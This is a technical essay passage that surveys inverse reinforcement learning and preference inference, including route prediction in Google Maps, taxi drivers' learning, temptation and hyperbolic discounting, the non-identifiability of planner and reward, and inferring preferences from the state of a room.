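The algorithm computes the expected counts without listing the routes. It works backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) for all the ways to get there from each stretch of road. These sums give the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to find the expected number of times a driver uses each road.

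Maximum entropy IRL applies the Boltzmann rule to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's method applies it at each junction. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch, the driver first chooses between that stretch and the third route. A rule that scores each option only by its best onward route gives the third route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third.

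### Two routes worked by hand

Suppose a driver can reach the station by 5 miles of highway or 3 miles of local streets, and takes the highway on 8 of 10 trips. The observed averages are 0.8 × 5 = 4 highway miles and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 local miles per trip.

With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of 0.5, so the expected distances are 2.5 highway miles and 1.5 local miles. The highway figure is 1.5 miles too low and the local figure is 0.9 miles too high. If each adjustment is a tenth of the error, the new weights are 0.15 and −0.09. The highway route then has a reward of 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, and the local route 3 × −0.09 = −0.27. The probability of the highway route rises to e^0.75/(e^0.75 + e^−0.27), which is 0.73.

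| | Highway weight | Local weight | Probability of highway route | Expected highway miles | Expected local miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| After one adjustment | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.73 | 3.67 | 0.80 |
| After two | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.78 | 3.88 | 0.67 |
| After many | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.60 |

The adjustments stop when the highway route is ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

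### Why the reward remains ambiguous

A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour by a perfect planner. If every road has a reward of zero, all routes have the same total and tie for best, including the one the driver took.

Maximum entropy IRL can reject this explanation here. With zero weights, the probability of the driver's exact sequence of ten choices is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. With the final weights it is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.007, which is about 7 times as high. The method also determines the routes' probabilities, but not necessarily the weights. Only the difference between the two routes' rewards matters in this example, so any weights that make the highway route's reward 1.39 higher fit equally well.

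Suppose the same driver then makes another trip, which takes either 10 miles of highway or 2 miles of local streets.

| Highway weight | Local weight | Probability of highway, first trip | Probability of highway, new trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0 | −0.46 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The first set of weights implies that the driver enjoys every highway mile, while the third implies that the driver dislikes highways, but less than local streets. Data from the new trip would distinguish between the two, which is one reason to observe many different trips.

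Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited trips. Suppose a model gives every road its own cost, and we add one unit to the cost of each road leading into a certain junction and subtract one from each road leading out. A route through the junction costs the same as before. For trips that start or end there, the cost of every route changes by the same amount, so the routes' probabilities stay the same. No record of trips could therefore show which set of costs is right. The ambiguity is worse if the observer doesn't know how the driver plans.

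### Predicting turns, routes and destinations

Ziebart and colleagues couldn't check their weights against the drivers' true preferences, so they tested how well their model predicted routes held out from training. In the first paper, the route their model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. Two other IRL methods did nearly as well. Maximum margin planning, which finds a reward that makes the observed route clearly better than the alternatives, scored 75.3%, and the rule that chooses at each junction scored up to 77.7%.

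*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate penalty for each stretch of road. It compared the model with Markov models, which predict a turn from how often drivers had taken it before in similar circumstances.

| Method | Next turn correct | Average distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | – | – |
| Best Markov model | 86.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
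| Fastest route | – | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 93.2% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The Markov models did worse when the researchers gave them a more precise destination, because few earlier trips in their data went to exactly the same place. Trips elsewhere can still help estimate a reward for types of road. The improvement from 78.8% to 82.6% between the papers is harder to interpret, since the second model had more information and trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%.

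The model can also predict a driver's destination. It applies Bayes' rule to the part of the route driven so far, much as people did with the aliens in the maze, but uses preferences learned from real trips. After a tenth of the trip, its average error was 6.7 km, compared with 7.7 km for Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes, and 9.3 km for the best Markov model. After nine tenths, the errors were 3.3, 3.7 and 6.4 km. Predestination was slightly better at some points in between, so the learned preferences helped less with predicting destinations than with predicting routes.

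The same approach works on other everyday behaviour, though the evidence is thinner. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied it to time-use records from 12,248 people. Their model needed an average of 118.3 bits to encode a person's day, compared with 122.6 for a Markov model. This is a small gain, given that their model also used people's age and gender.

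### Inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. It used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for testing, all from people navigating with Google Maps. Some of them were probably following its directions, so their routes may partly reflect what the app already recommended.

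The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also compressed the road network. They merged each stretch of road that had only one exit with the next stretch, since the driver had no choice to make there. They split stretches with unusually many exits into several states with fewer exits each, which saved memory because the computer reserves the same number of slots for every state. Together these steps made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy.

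Planning was the largest remaining use of computation. Maximum margin planning only has to find the best route, which standard search algorithms do quickly, but it works poorly when drivers don't always take the best route. Maximum entropy IRL handles such drivers better because it considers all routes, but this takes much more computation.

Barnes and colleagues combined the two in Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). For the first H steps away from the observed route, RHIP considers all the ways a driver might go. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the best route to the destination. With H = 0 it is equivalent to maximum margin planning, with H = 1 to a version of Ramachandran and Amir's method, and with unlimited H to maximum entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest people may also plan carefully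 for the near future and only roughly beyond it, but a slightly better fit is weak evidence for that.

Training the full model would have taken 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, so the work was split across many. Once the model was trained, the researchers could compute the reward of every road in advance, and an ordinary search could then find the route with the highest total reward.

### What the 16–24% improvement measures

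The paper reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality, which is the relative increase in how often the system's top route exactly matches the one a person took. The table shows this match rate for different reward models, some of which the researchers tested only in nine metropolitan areas. Two-wheelers are vehicles such as mopeds and scooters.

| Method | Driving, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas | Driving, worldwide |
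|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 49.4% | – |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% | – |
| RHIP, separate adjustment for each road link | 49.3% | 54.1% | – |
| RHIP, neural network and separate adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

The 16% is the worldwide increase for driving, from 42.8% to 49.6%, or about 7 more exact matches per 100 trips. The 24% is for two-wheelers and covers only the nine areas, because the researchers had no worldwide data for them. Exact matching is a strict test, since a route that differs by a single side street fails. Average overlap between the suggested and actual routes, which gives partial credit, rose only from 69.1% to 72.1% for driving worldwide. Neither measure shows whether people arrived sooner or liked the new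 routes better.

Most of the gain came from applying IRL with a detailed reward model, and very little from RHIP itself. In the nine areas, RHIP's match rate was only about 0.2 percentage points higher than the next-best IRL method's for both driving and two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call these differences statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

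The separate adjustments for road links helped much more, and some of them correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked one road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it, so the model gave that stretch of road a large positive reward. The drivers knew the road was open, but the model could only represent that knowledge as a preference for the road.

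*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that the model also improved routes in live experiments with users, but gives no figures. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Liang and colleagues that aims to make such models easier to interpret. It trains a simple choice model to imitate a complex IRL model, so that researchers can read preferences from the simple model's weights. Those weights can still reflect the same mistakes about why people chose a route.

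### Where Shenzhen's taxi drivers look for passengers

The same problem arises when drivers learn. In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) used GPS records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen to study where drivers go to find their next passenger. They divided the city into 1,158 squares and the day into five-minute intervals. At each step, a driver without a passenger could stay put or move to a neighbouring square.

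The researchers estimated how much weight each driver gave to ten features. Four "profile" features describe the driver's circumstances, such as the distance from home and the time left in the shift. The other six, called "habit" features, describe an area's traffic, number of taxi pickups, trip lengths, and distance from the train station and the airport. These aren't habits in the psychological sense, since a driver could head for the station after careful thought.

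In *DHPA*, a longer version of the study, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) looked at high-earning drivers between July and December 2016. They compared the 200 whose hourly earnings rose most, 200 whose earnings barely changed, and the 200 whose earnings fell most.

Drivers whose earnings rose showed no detectable change in their weights on profile features. Their weights on the number of pickups and on traffic did change, and both changes remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Drivers with steady earnings showed no significant changes. Those whose earnings fell changed most of their habit weights and, by the end of the year, one or two profile weights. This fits the idea that some preferences are stable while others change with experience, though failing to detect a change doesn't prove there was none.

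But the drivers may have wanted the same thing all along. Among those whose earnings rose, 62% put less weight on areas with many pickups. Pan and colleagues attribute this to crowding, which makes each trip take longer and lowers the driver's hourly earnings. A driver who learned this would start avoiding such areas to make more money, without valuing anything differently. The model cannot represent what a driver knows about the city, so the preferences it infers can change when only the driver's knowledge has changed.

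The method also assumes that drivers are already close to the best strategy for getting what they want, so the researchers started with high earners. But they also chose the group because its earnings rose so much, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. One of these drivers, whom they call John, went from earning about 42 yuan an hour to 52. If John mainly wanted money, he was far from his best strategy in July, and his July weights partly reflect his mistakes.

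A second paper from the same group, *Is Reinforcement Learning the Choice of Human Learners?* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2020), makes nearly the opposite assumption, treating income as a fixed reward and letting the drivers' strategies change. It found that drivers whose earnings rose tended to change their choices as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, by doing more of what had paid better than average. The first paper uses records from the same taxis but describes the drivers as changing their preferences, whereas this one describes them as learning to satisfy a preference they already had. Learning seems the more plausible explanation for people who drive taxis for a living, but the GPS records alone can't rule out a change in preferences.

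### Predicting what drivers do after a change

Getting the description right matters most when circumstances change. Tran, Bui and Mai note in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) that a reward can reproduce current behaviour and still poorly predict the effects of a new toll or road closure. They reviewed the field and found only limited evidence on how well such models predict the effects of real changes or work on road networks they weren't trained on. Barnes and colleagues tested their regional models in other regions, and accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, but local road conditions or map errors could also contribute.

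A change in Shenzhen could help separate the possible explanations, like the fence that hid the commuter's river. If a new metro line took away most of the passengers at the train station, drivers who went there for the money should leave once they noticed, while drivers who liked waiting there might stay. A model with a fixed weight on distance to the station would predict that both groups keep coming back.

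## The doughnut shop: inferring the preferences of people who give in to temptation

Maximum entropy IRL allows for drivers who don't take the best route, but it treats their mistakes as random. Many human mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who smokes every day but wishes they could stop makes the same choice each time, so an observer who expects random errors will conclude that they want to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) points out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. The paper's model allows for two kinds of systematic mistake, false beliefs and giving in to temptation, and infers them together with the person's preferences.

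### How a preference can reverse

People usually care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting, this follows the formula:

discounted value = value / (1 + k × delay)

The number k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

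Suppose Alice is walking to lunch. She will pass a doughnut shop, worth 6 to her, after four steps and reach a vegetarian café, worth 10, after six. With k = 1, she prefers the café when she sets out but the doughnut shop when she reaches it.

| Where Alice is | Café | Doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/(1 + 6) = 1.43 | 6/(1 + 4) = 1.20 |
| Two steps from the shop | 10/(1 + 4) = 2.00 | 6/(1 + 2) = 2.00 |
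| At the shop door | 10/(1 + 2) = 3.33 | 6/(1 + 0) = 6.00 |

The standard models in earlier sections can't produce this reversal. They use exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, so whichever option is ahead stays ahead. With a factor of 0.9, the café leads by 5.31 to 3.94 at the start and by 8.10 to 6 at the door. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They also cite extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

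Economists call agents like Alice naive. She plans as if she will keep comparing the options the way she does now, so she doesn't expect to stop for doughnuts. A sophisticated agent discounts the same way but predicts her own choices correctly. Suppose Beth is sophisticated and has the same tastes as Alice, and a side street leads to the café in seven steps without passing the shop. Beth knows that if she takes the main road she will stop for doughnuts, which are worth 1.20 to her now. The side street is worth 10/(1 + 7), or 1.25, so she takes the longer route to avoid temptation.

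### What an observer concludes

Suppose an observer watches Beth on three days. On the first two, roadworks close the side street, and she stops for doughnuts. On the third, the side street is open and she takes it to the café. The observer initially thinks it equally likely that the café is worth 10 to her and doughnuts 6, or the reverse. The observer models her choices with the Boltzmann rule, using β = 1.

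| What the observer has seen | Probability that Beth prefers the café, assuming no discounting | The same, assuming a sophisticated agent with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts once | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Doughnuts twice | below 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Doughnuts twice, then the side street | 0.01 | 0.67 |

An observer who ignores discounting expects someone who prefers the café to choose doughnuts at the door with probability 0.02, so each doughnut makes this observer more confident, wrongly, that the person prefers doughnuts. An observer who accounts for discounting puts the probability at 0.94 and so learns little from the choice at the door. This observer learns much more when the person takes the side street, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to go that way.

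Evans and colleagues gave their model a similar record, in which an agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. The model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise, which made its predictions of later choices vague.

Their model had a harder task than the observer in the table, because it also had to infer k and whether the agent was sophisticated. It used Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of rewards, beliefs, k, noise and type of agent. Each restaurant also had two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, so a meal could be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

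Giving in to temptation explains behaviour only if the rewards fall within a certain range. If Alice has k = 1 and doughnuts are worth 6 to her, the café must be worth more than 8.4 or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 18 or she wouldn't have stopped at the shop. An observer who knows she is naive can therefore learn quite a lot from one failed trip to the café. But false beliefs could also explain some of these walks. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may have gone that way hoping for noodles.

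### How people explained the same walks

In the first of three experiments, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people either Alice's walk or Beth's. The map had a second branch of the doughnut shop nearer the start, so someone who only wanted doughnuts could have gone there. Participants had already seen Alice or Beth go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. They rated four explanations, which the researchers had chosen from the ones that people wrote most often in a pilot study. Participants rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above a wish for variety or a simple liking for doughnuts or long walks.

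In the second experiment, 71 people explained the walks in their own words without seeing the earlier trips. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also gave temptation a lower score, because that explanation requires a narrow range of rewards. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, but this is a weak test because the only remaining category was "other".

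In the third experiment, 50 people saw the agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% said it preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but if each person answered once, a 95% interval should be about twice as wide. The result is therefore compatible with guessing. It is still evidence that many people didn't just count visits, since anyone who did would have answered doughnuts.

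As in the maze experiments, the agent had no preferences of its own to check these answers against. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

### Which of Alice's preferences counts

Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as what Alice really prefers and her choice at the shop door as a lapse. That reasonably describes a smoker who wants to stop, but it is less obviously right for someone choosing lunch. When Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, used cake as an example of a short-term temptation on the podcast AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan objected that people can care about living a long time and also sensibly eat some cake.

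Shah agreed, but pointed out a different problem with assuming that people plan perfectly. An observer who assumes this can explain any mistake as a preference by drawing enough distinctions between outcomes. For example, if someone wears a seat belt and eats cake, the observer can conclude that they mind dying in a crash but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

Even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts future rewards may be unable to tell what is good for them. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. The first row below uses their rewards, and the second uses invented ones. Going home is worth 0, each stage comes one step after the last, and k is 1.

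| Buying | Exercising | Afterwards | Value of buying, at the start | Value of exercising, once at the gym | Undiscounted total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | 13 |
| 1 | 9 | −20 | 1 | −1 | −10 |

Two naive agents each buy a gym membership and then go home instead of exercising. The first dislikes exercise and misses out on a large benefit by skipping it. The second likes having a membership and enjoys exercise, but would suffer for it later. A friend who wanted to help should encourage the first to exercise and the second not to, even though the two behave identically.

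Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment with a limited number of steps. An agent that discounts hyperbolically could behave in exactly the same way with a different reward, one that calls for a different plan under exponential discounting at every discount rate except one. Even unlimited data from that environment wouldn't show which reward the agent has, but data from another environment might, since the first agent here would agree to book a session 30 steps ahead and the second would not.

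### Many planners fit the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate's observer knows how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing this. Their observer still has full knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every possible state, and has to divide this behaviour into a planner and a reward. A planner and reward are compatible with the behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly that behaviour.

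Their first proof is very short. Take any reward at all, and define a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour. This pair is compatible, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Here are five accounts of Alice's lunch:

| Planner | Reward | What Alice wants on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Naive planner that discounts hyperbolically | Café 10, doughnuts 6 | Lunch at the café |
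| Perfect planner | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what she does |
| Perverse planner, which picks the worst action | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |
| Fixed routine | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| The naive planner, but with the sign of every reward reversed before planning | Café −10, doughnuts −6 | To avoid both, especially the café |

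All five predict the same behaviour everywhere, including on streets where nobody has ever seen Alice, so watching her for longer can't help us choose between them. This is worse than the ambiguity in the taxi drivers' rewards, which remained even though the researchers had held the planner fixed.

A machine that tried to help Alice could do a lot of harm if it chose the wrong pair. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever such a machine does, some reward would make its regret at least half the largest possible. A machine that can't rule out any reward therefore always risks that much regret.

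### Why the simplest account may be wrong

Scientists often have to choose among theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for the true planner and reward is 5,000 bits long. Running that planner on that reward produces Alice's behaviour, so perhaps 10 more bits of instructions would give a program that outputs what she does. Another 10 bits could turn that program into a fixed routine with a reward of zero. The fixed routine needs at most 5,020 bits, and possibly far fewer if her behaviour has a shorter description. The same argument applies to the perfect and perverse planners in the table. The last account needs only the original program and a few bits to reverse the signs.

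This doesn't yet show that the simplest account is wrong. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so an account 20 bits longer than the true one would start out about a million times less likely. For this prior to favor the fixed routine, the true account has to be substantially longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three arguments.

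The first argument is that the true account has to specify the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But those details also affect behaviour, so every account that fits the behaviour has to reproduce them. The second argument is more convincing. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and within them, and the same person may answer differently if the question is reworded. Any division into mistakes and preferences therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The third argument is that nobody has found a simple way to make this division despite centuries of trying, which suggests that none exists but doesn't prove it.

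The reversed account is a problem even if the conjecture is false. The two accounts are so close in length that the choice of programming language may determine which is shorter, so simplicity gives an observer very little reason to think Alice likes the café rather than hates it.

### What the proof leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't affect prediction, because all the compatible accounts make the same predictions. It also doesn't show that preferences are unknowable. People routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably.

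The assumption that Alice plans fairly well rules out the perverse planner and makes the reversed account very unlikely. But it favours the account in the second row of the table, where she plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what she does. To exclude that account, the observer also needs an assumption about what people can want. Evans and colleagues made one by attaching rewards to restaurants and not to turning left.

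Evidence from inside the agent could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to stay in against Bob. She may want to win and think her cards are good enough, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her action is the same either way, but her calculations would differ. If she were a computer program, an observer could check whether the program estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the observer can tell what the agent's internal variables represent, which is much harder with a brain than with a program.

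### Learning the planner from data

An observer might try to learn people's biases instead of listing them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. Their example is a student who allows two weeks to write a paper and misses the deadline, probably because the student underestimated the work. An observer who attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

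Shah and colleagues knew about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they added assumptions. The main one is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to a perfect planner.

If the observer knows the rewards for some tasks, the network first learns the planner from the person's behaviour on those tasks. The researchers then hold the planner constant and use it to infer the remaining rewards. If the observer knows none of the rewards, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner. The researchers then adjust the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

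They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated agent in small mazes. Some agents were naive or sophisticated discounters, some looked only a short way ahead, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the agents also chose with Boltzmann noise. They scored each inferred reward by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the greatest possible true reward the resulting plan earned.

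Learning the planner raised the average score to 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% with the near-perfect starting point. Networks trained on a wrong assumption about the agent scored 67.0% if they assumed perfect planning and 79.7% if they assumed Boltzmann choice. All of these comparisons used the same kind of network, which only approximates planning. The next table shows the results of replacing that network with an exact planning algorithm, using data from agents that planned perfectly.

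| Planner used by the observer | True reward earned with the inferred reward | Moves predicted correctly in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with no near-perfect starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Learned, with a near-perfect starting point | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Exact | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The learned planner with no starting point predicted the agents' moves best, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a wrong planner can make up for a wrong reward. The exact planner inferred the best reward but predicted moves poorly, partly because several moves are often equally good. Held-out prediction is therefore a weak check on an inferred reward when the observer has learned the planner from the same behaviour.

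Shah and colleagues tested only simulated agents and conclude that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan. That is true for the agents without noise, where the exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9%. But for the agent whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner scored only 8.7%, while both learned planners scored above 90%.

In the interview with Filan, Shah was less enthusiastic about this line of work and thought that a Boltzmann model was often a reasonable choice. He also explained that it goes wrong when people make systematic mistakes. The model treats mistakes as random, so to fit a systematic one without changing the reward, it has to assume that the person erred by chance every time they faced the choice. That is unlikely, so the model will tend to infer that they wanted the bad outcome.

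More recent work makes the assumptions about mistakes explicit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the researcher must state a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method then works out which rewards remain feasible, without needing a model of how the mistakes arise. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, earlier work on human error, including Evans's, also leaves out learning, so Alice would never learn to take the side street.

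### People who simplify the problem

Some apparent mistakes happen because people leave part of a situation out of their plans. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who would rather get coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. If she treats every building as an obstacle, she will go to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the way through will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

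Their model infers the reward and the person's simplified picture of the map together:

P(reward, simplified map | path) ∝ P(path | reward, simplified map) × P(reward, simplified map)

Rane and colleagues tested the joint model on mazes with two goals and blocks that had passable gaps. In the hardest case, the agent ignored the gaps and could reach its preferred goal in only one of three mazes. Because the agent went to the other goal twice, a standard model assigned a high probability to the agent preferring that one. The joint model inferred the correct preference.

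So did 70 of the 100 people who saw the same paths, compared with 98 or 99 in the three easier cases. Here the researchers had set the agent's preference, so they could check people's answers against the truth. People's answers correlated with the joint model's at 0.970 and with the standard model's at 0.757, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that some people overlook the gaps and that everyone goes to their favourite goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use these assumptions when given them.

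Later research tries to infer what someone overlooks. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that people try to track only a few objects, including those that matter for their plans. A driver who wants to overtake should notice a car in the passing lane and can ignore one parked at the roadside. The model scores each possible set of objects by how well the driver would do if they planned using only those objects, minus 1 for each object. It then adds a personal bias, such as a tendency to ignore ice.

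In one test, a simulated driver often overlooked ice and drove over it. The researchers tried to reproduce this with a standard IRL model that could include a bonus for driving on ice. Even with the best settings they could find, the model's driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly crossed only one of two ice patches that the original crossed about equally often. Here, the behaviour gave some evidence that driving over ice was a mistake rather than a preference. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers allowed only a few kinds of reward, and a separate reward for each move could still have matched the driver exactly.

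Banerjee and colleagues also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from real roads, using the equivalent of about 12 minutes of driving from each. Dangerous biases were harder to estimate in their simpler driving game. A driver who tends to ignore parked cars will still notice one that is about to cause a crash, so the bias has little effect on behaviour. The method also requires the reward to be known in advance. It avoids the ambiguity by fixing the reward and inferring the planner, whereas standard IRL fixes the planner and infers the reward. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both, and testing the method on human drivers, to future work.

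### Assumptions from language models

Language models are another source of normative assumptions. A weak chess move in a tournament is probably a blunder, but a parent who makes the same move against their young daughter may be trying to lose. Human writing is full of such explanations of why people act as they do, so a language model trained on it may be able to supply context that is missing from the behaviour itself. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the assumptions come from what other people have written and not from the observed person's actions.

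Researchers have begun to use language models in place of a planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, but each sees it from a different side and the robot doesn't know the person's target. For each possible target, a language model generates actions the person might take. The system compares these with what the person did and updates the probability of each target. It doesn't have to compute a perfect plan for every target, so it can in principle allow for human habits and mistakes. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* divides the work similarly for choices between restaurants.

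This approach depends on how closely the actions a language model rates as plausible match what people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a task that psychologists had used with people. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using one solution they had found or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little.

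A model that chooses goals unlike a person's may still describe people's goals well, since choosing and describing are different tasks. The lack of variety in its choices is a greater concern if it carries over to its descriptions. A language model trained on many accounts of people who regret eating doughnuts may infer that Alice really wanted to go to the café. That could be true of most people who take her route but not of someone who set out for the café, smelled the doughnuts and was glad to change her mind.

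## An unbroken vase: preferences inferred from the state of a room

In every case so far, the observer could watch someone act. A robot that has just arrived in a house hasn't seen anyone act, but the house contains evidence of what its occupants want. If an unbroken vase stands in a walkway, the people who live there have probably been stepping around it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). They worried about what people forget to tell robots. Suppose the owner asks a robot to go to the purple door and doesn't mention the vase. If the robot values only reaching the door, it will take the shortest path and knock the vase over.

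In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a blog post about the work, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) argue that an owner who wanted the vase broken would have broken it already, and one who didn't care would probably have knocked it over. That leaves an owner who wants it intact. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence of what she wants, because a vase gets dusty without any effort from her.

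### Adding up the possible pasts

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It treats the present state of the room as the end of a sequence of actions that nobody recorded, and scores each possible reward by how probable it makes that state:

P(present state | reward) = sum of P(history | reward) over all histories that end in that state

The probability of each history comes from a planner that follows the Boltzmann choice rule.

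Suppose the owner has crossed the room twice. She used either the main door, which puts the vase in her way, or the side door, which doesn't, and the robot assigns the two doors equal probability. Stepping around the vase takes 1 unit of effort. Breaking it is worth −3 to her if she wants it intact, 0 if she is indifferent and 1 if she wants it broken. If β is 1 and she thinks only about the current crossing, she steps around the vase with probability 0.88 if she wants it intact, 0.27 if she is indifferent and 0.12 if she wants it broken.

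| History | Vase now | Probability if she wants it intact | If she is indifferent | If she wants it broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side door, never passes the vase | Intact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Main door, steps around it twice | Intact | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Main door, steps around it once, then breaks it | Broken | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Main door, breaks it on the first crossing | Broken | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
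| Total for an intact vase | | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

With equal priors, the posterior probability that she wants the vase intact is 0.89/(0.89 + 0.54 + 0.51), or 0.46. This is only modestly higher than the prior of 0.33, because she may have used the side door, which would have left the vase intact whatever she wanted. If the robot knew that she had used the main door, the posterior would be 0.90.

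In RLSP, as in the taxi study, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. RLSP searches for the weights that best explain the present state, rather than choosing from a short list of rewards like the one above. For each possible past, it works out how the weights would have to change to make that past more probable. It then averages these changes, giving more influence to pasts that are more likely given how the room looks now. In a small grid, a computer can do this without listing every past.

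The robot then combines what it has inferred with what the owner asked for:

final reward = reward inferred from the room + λ × reward for the stated task

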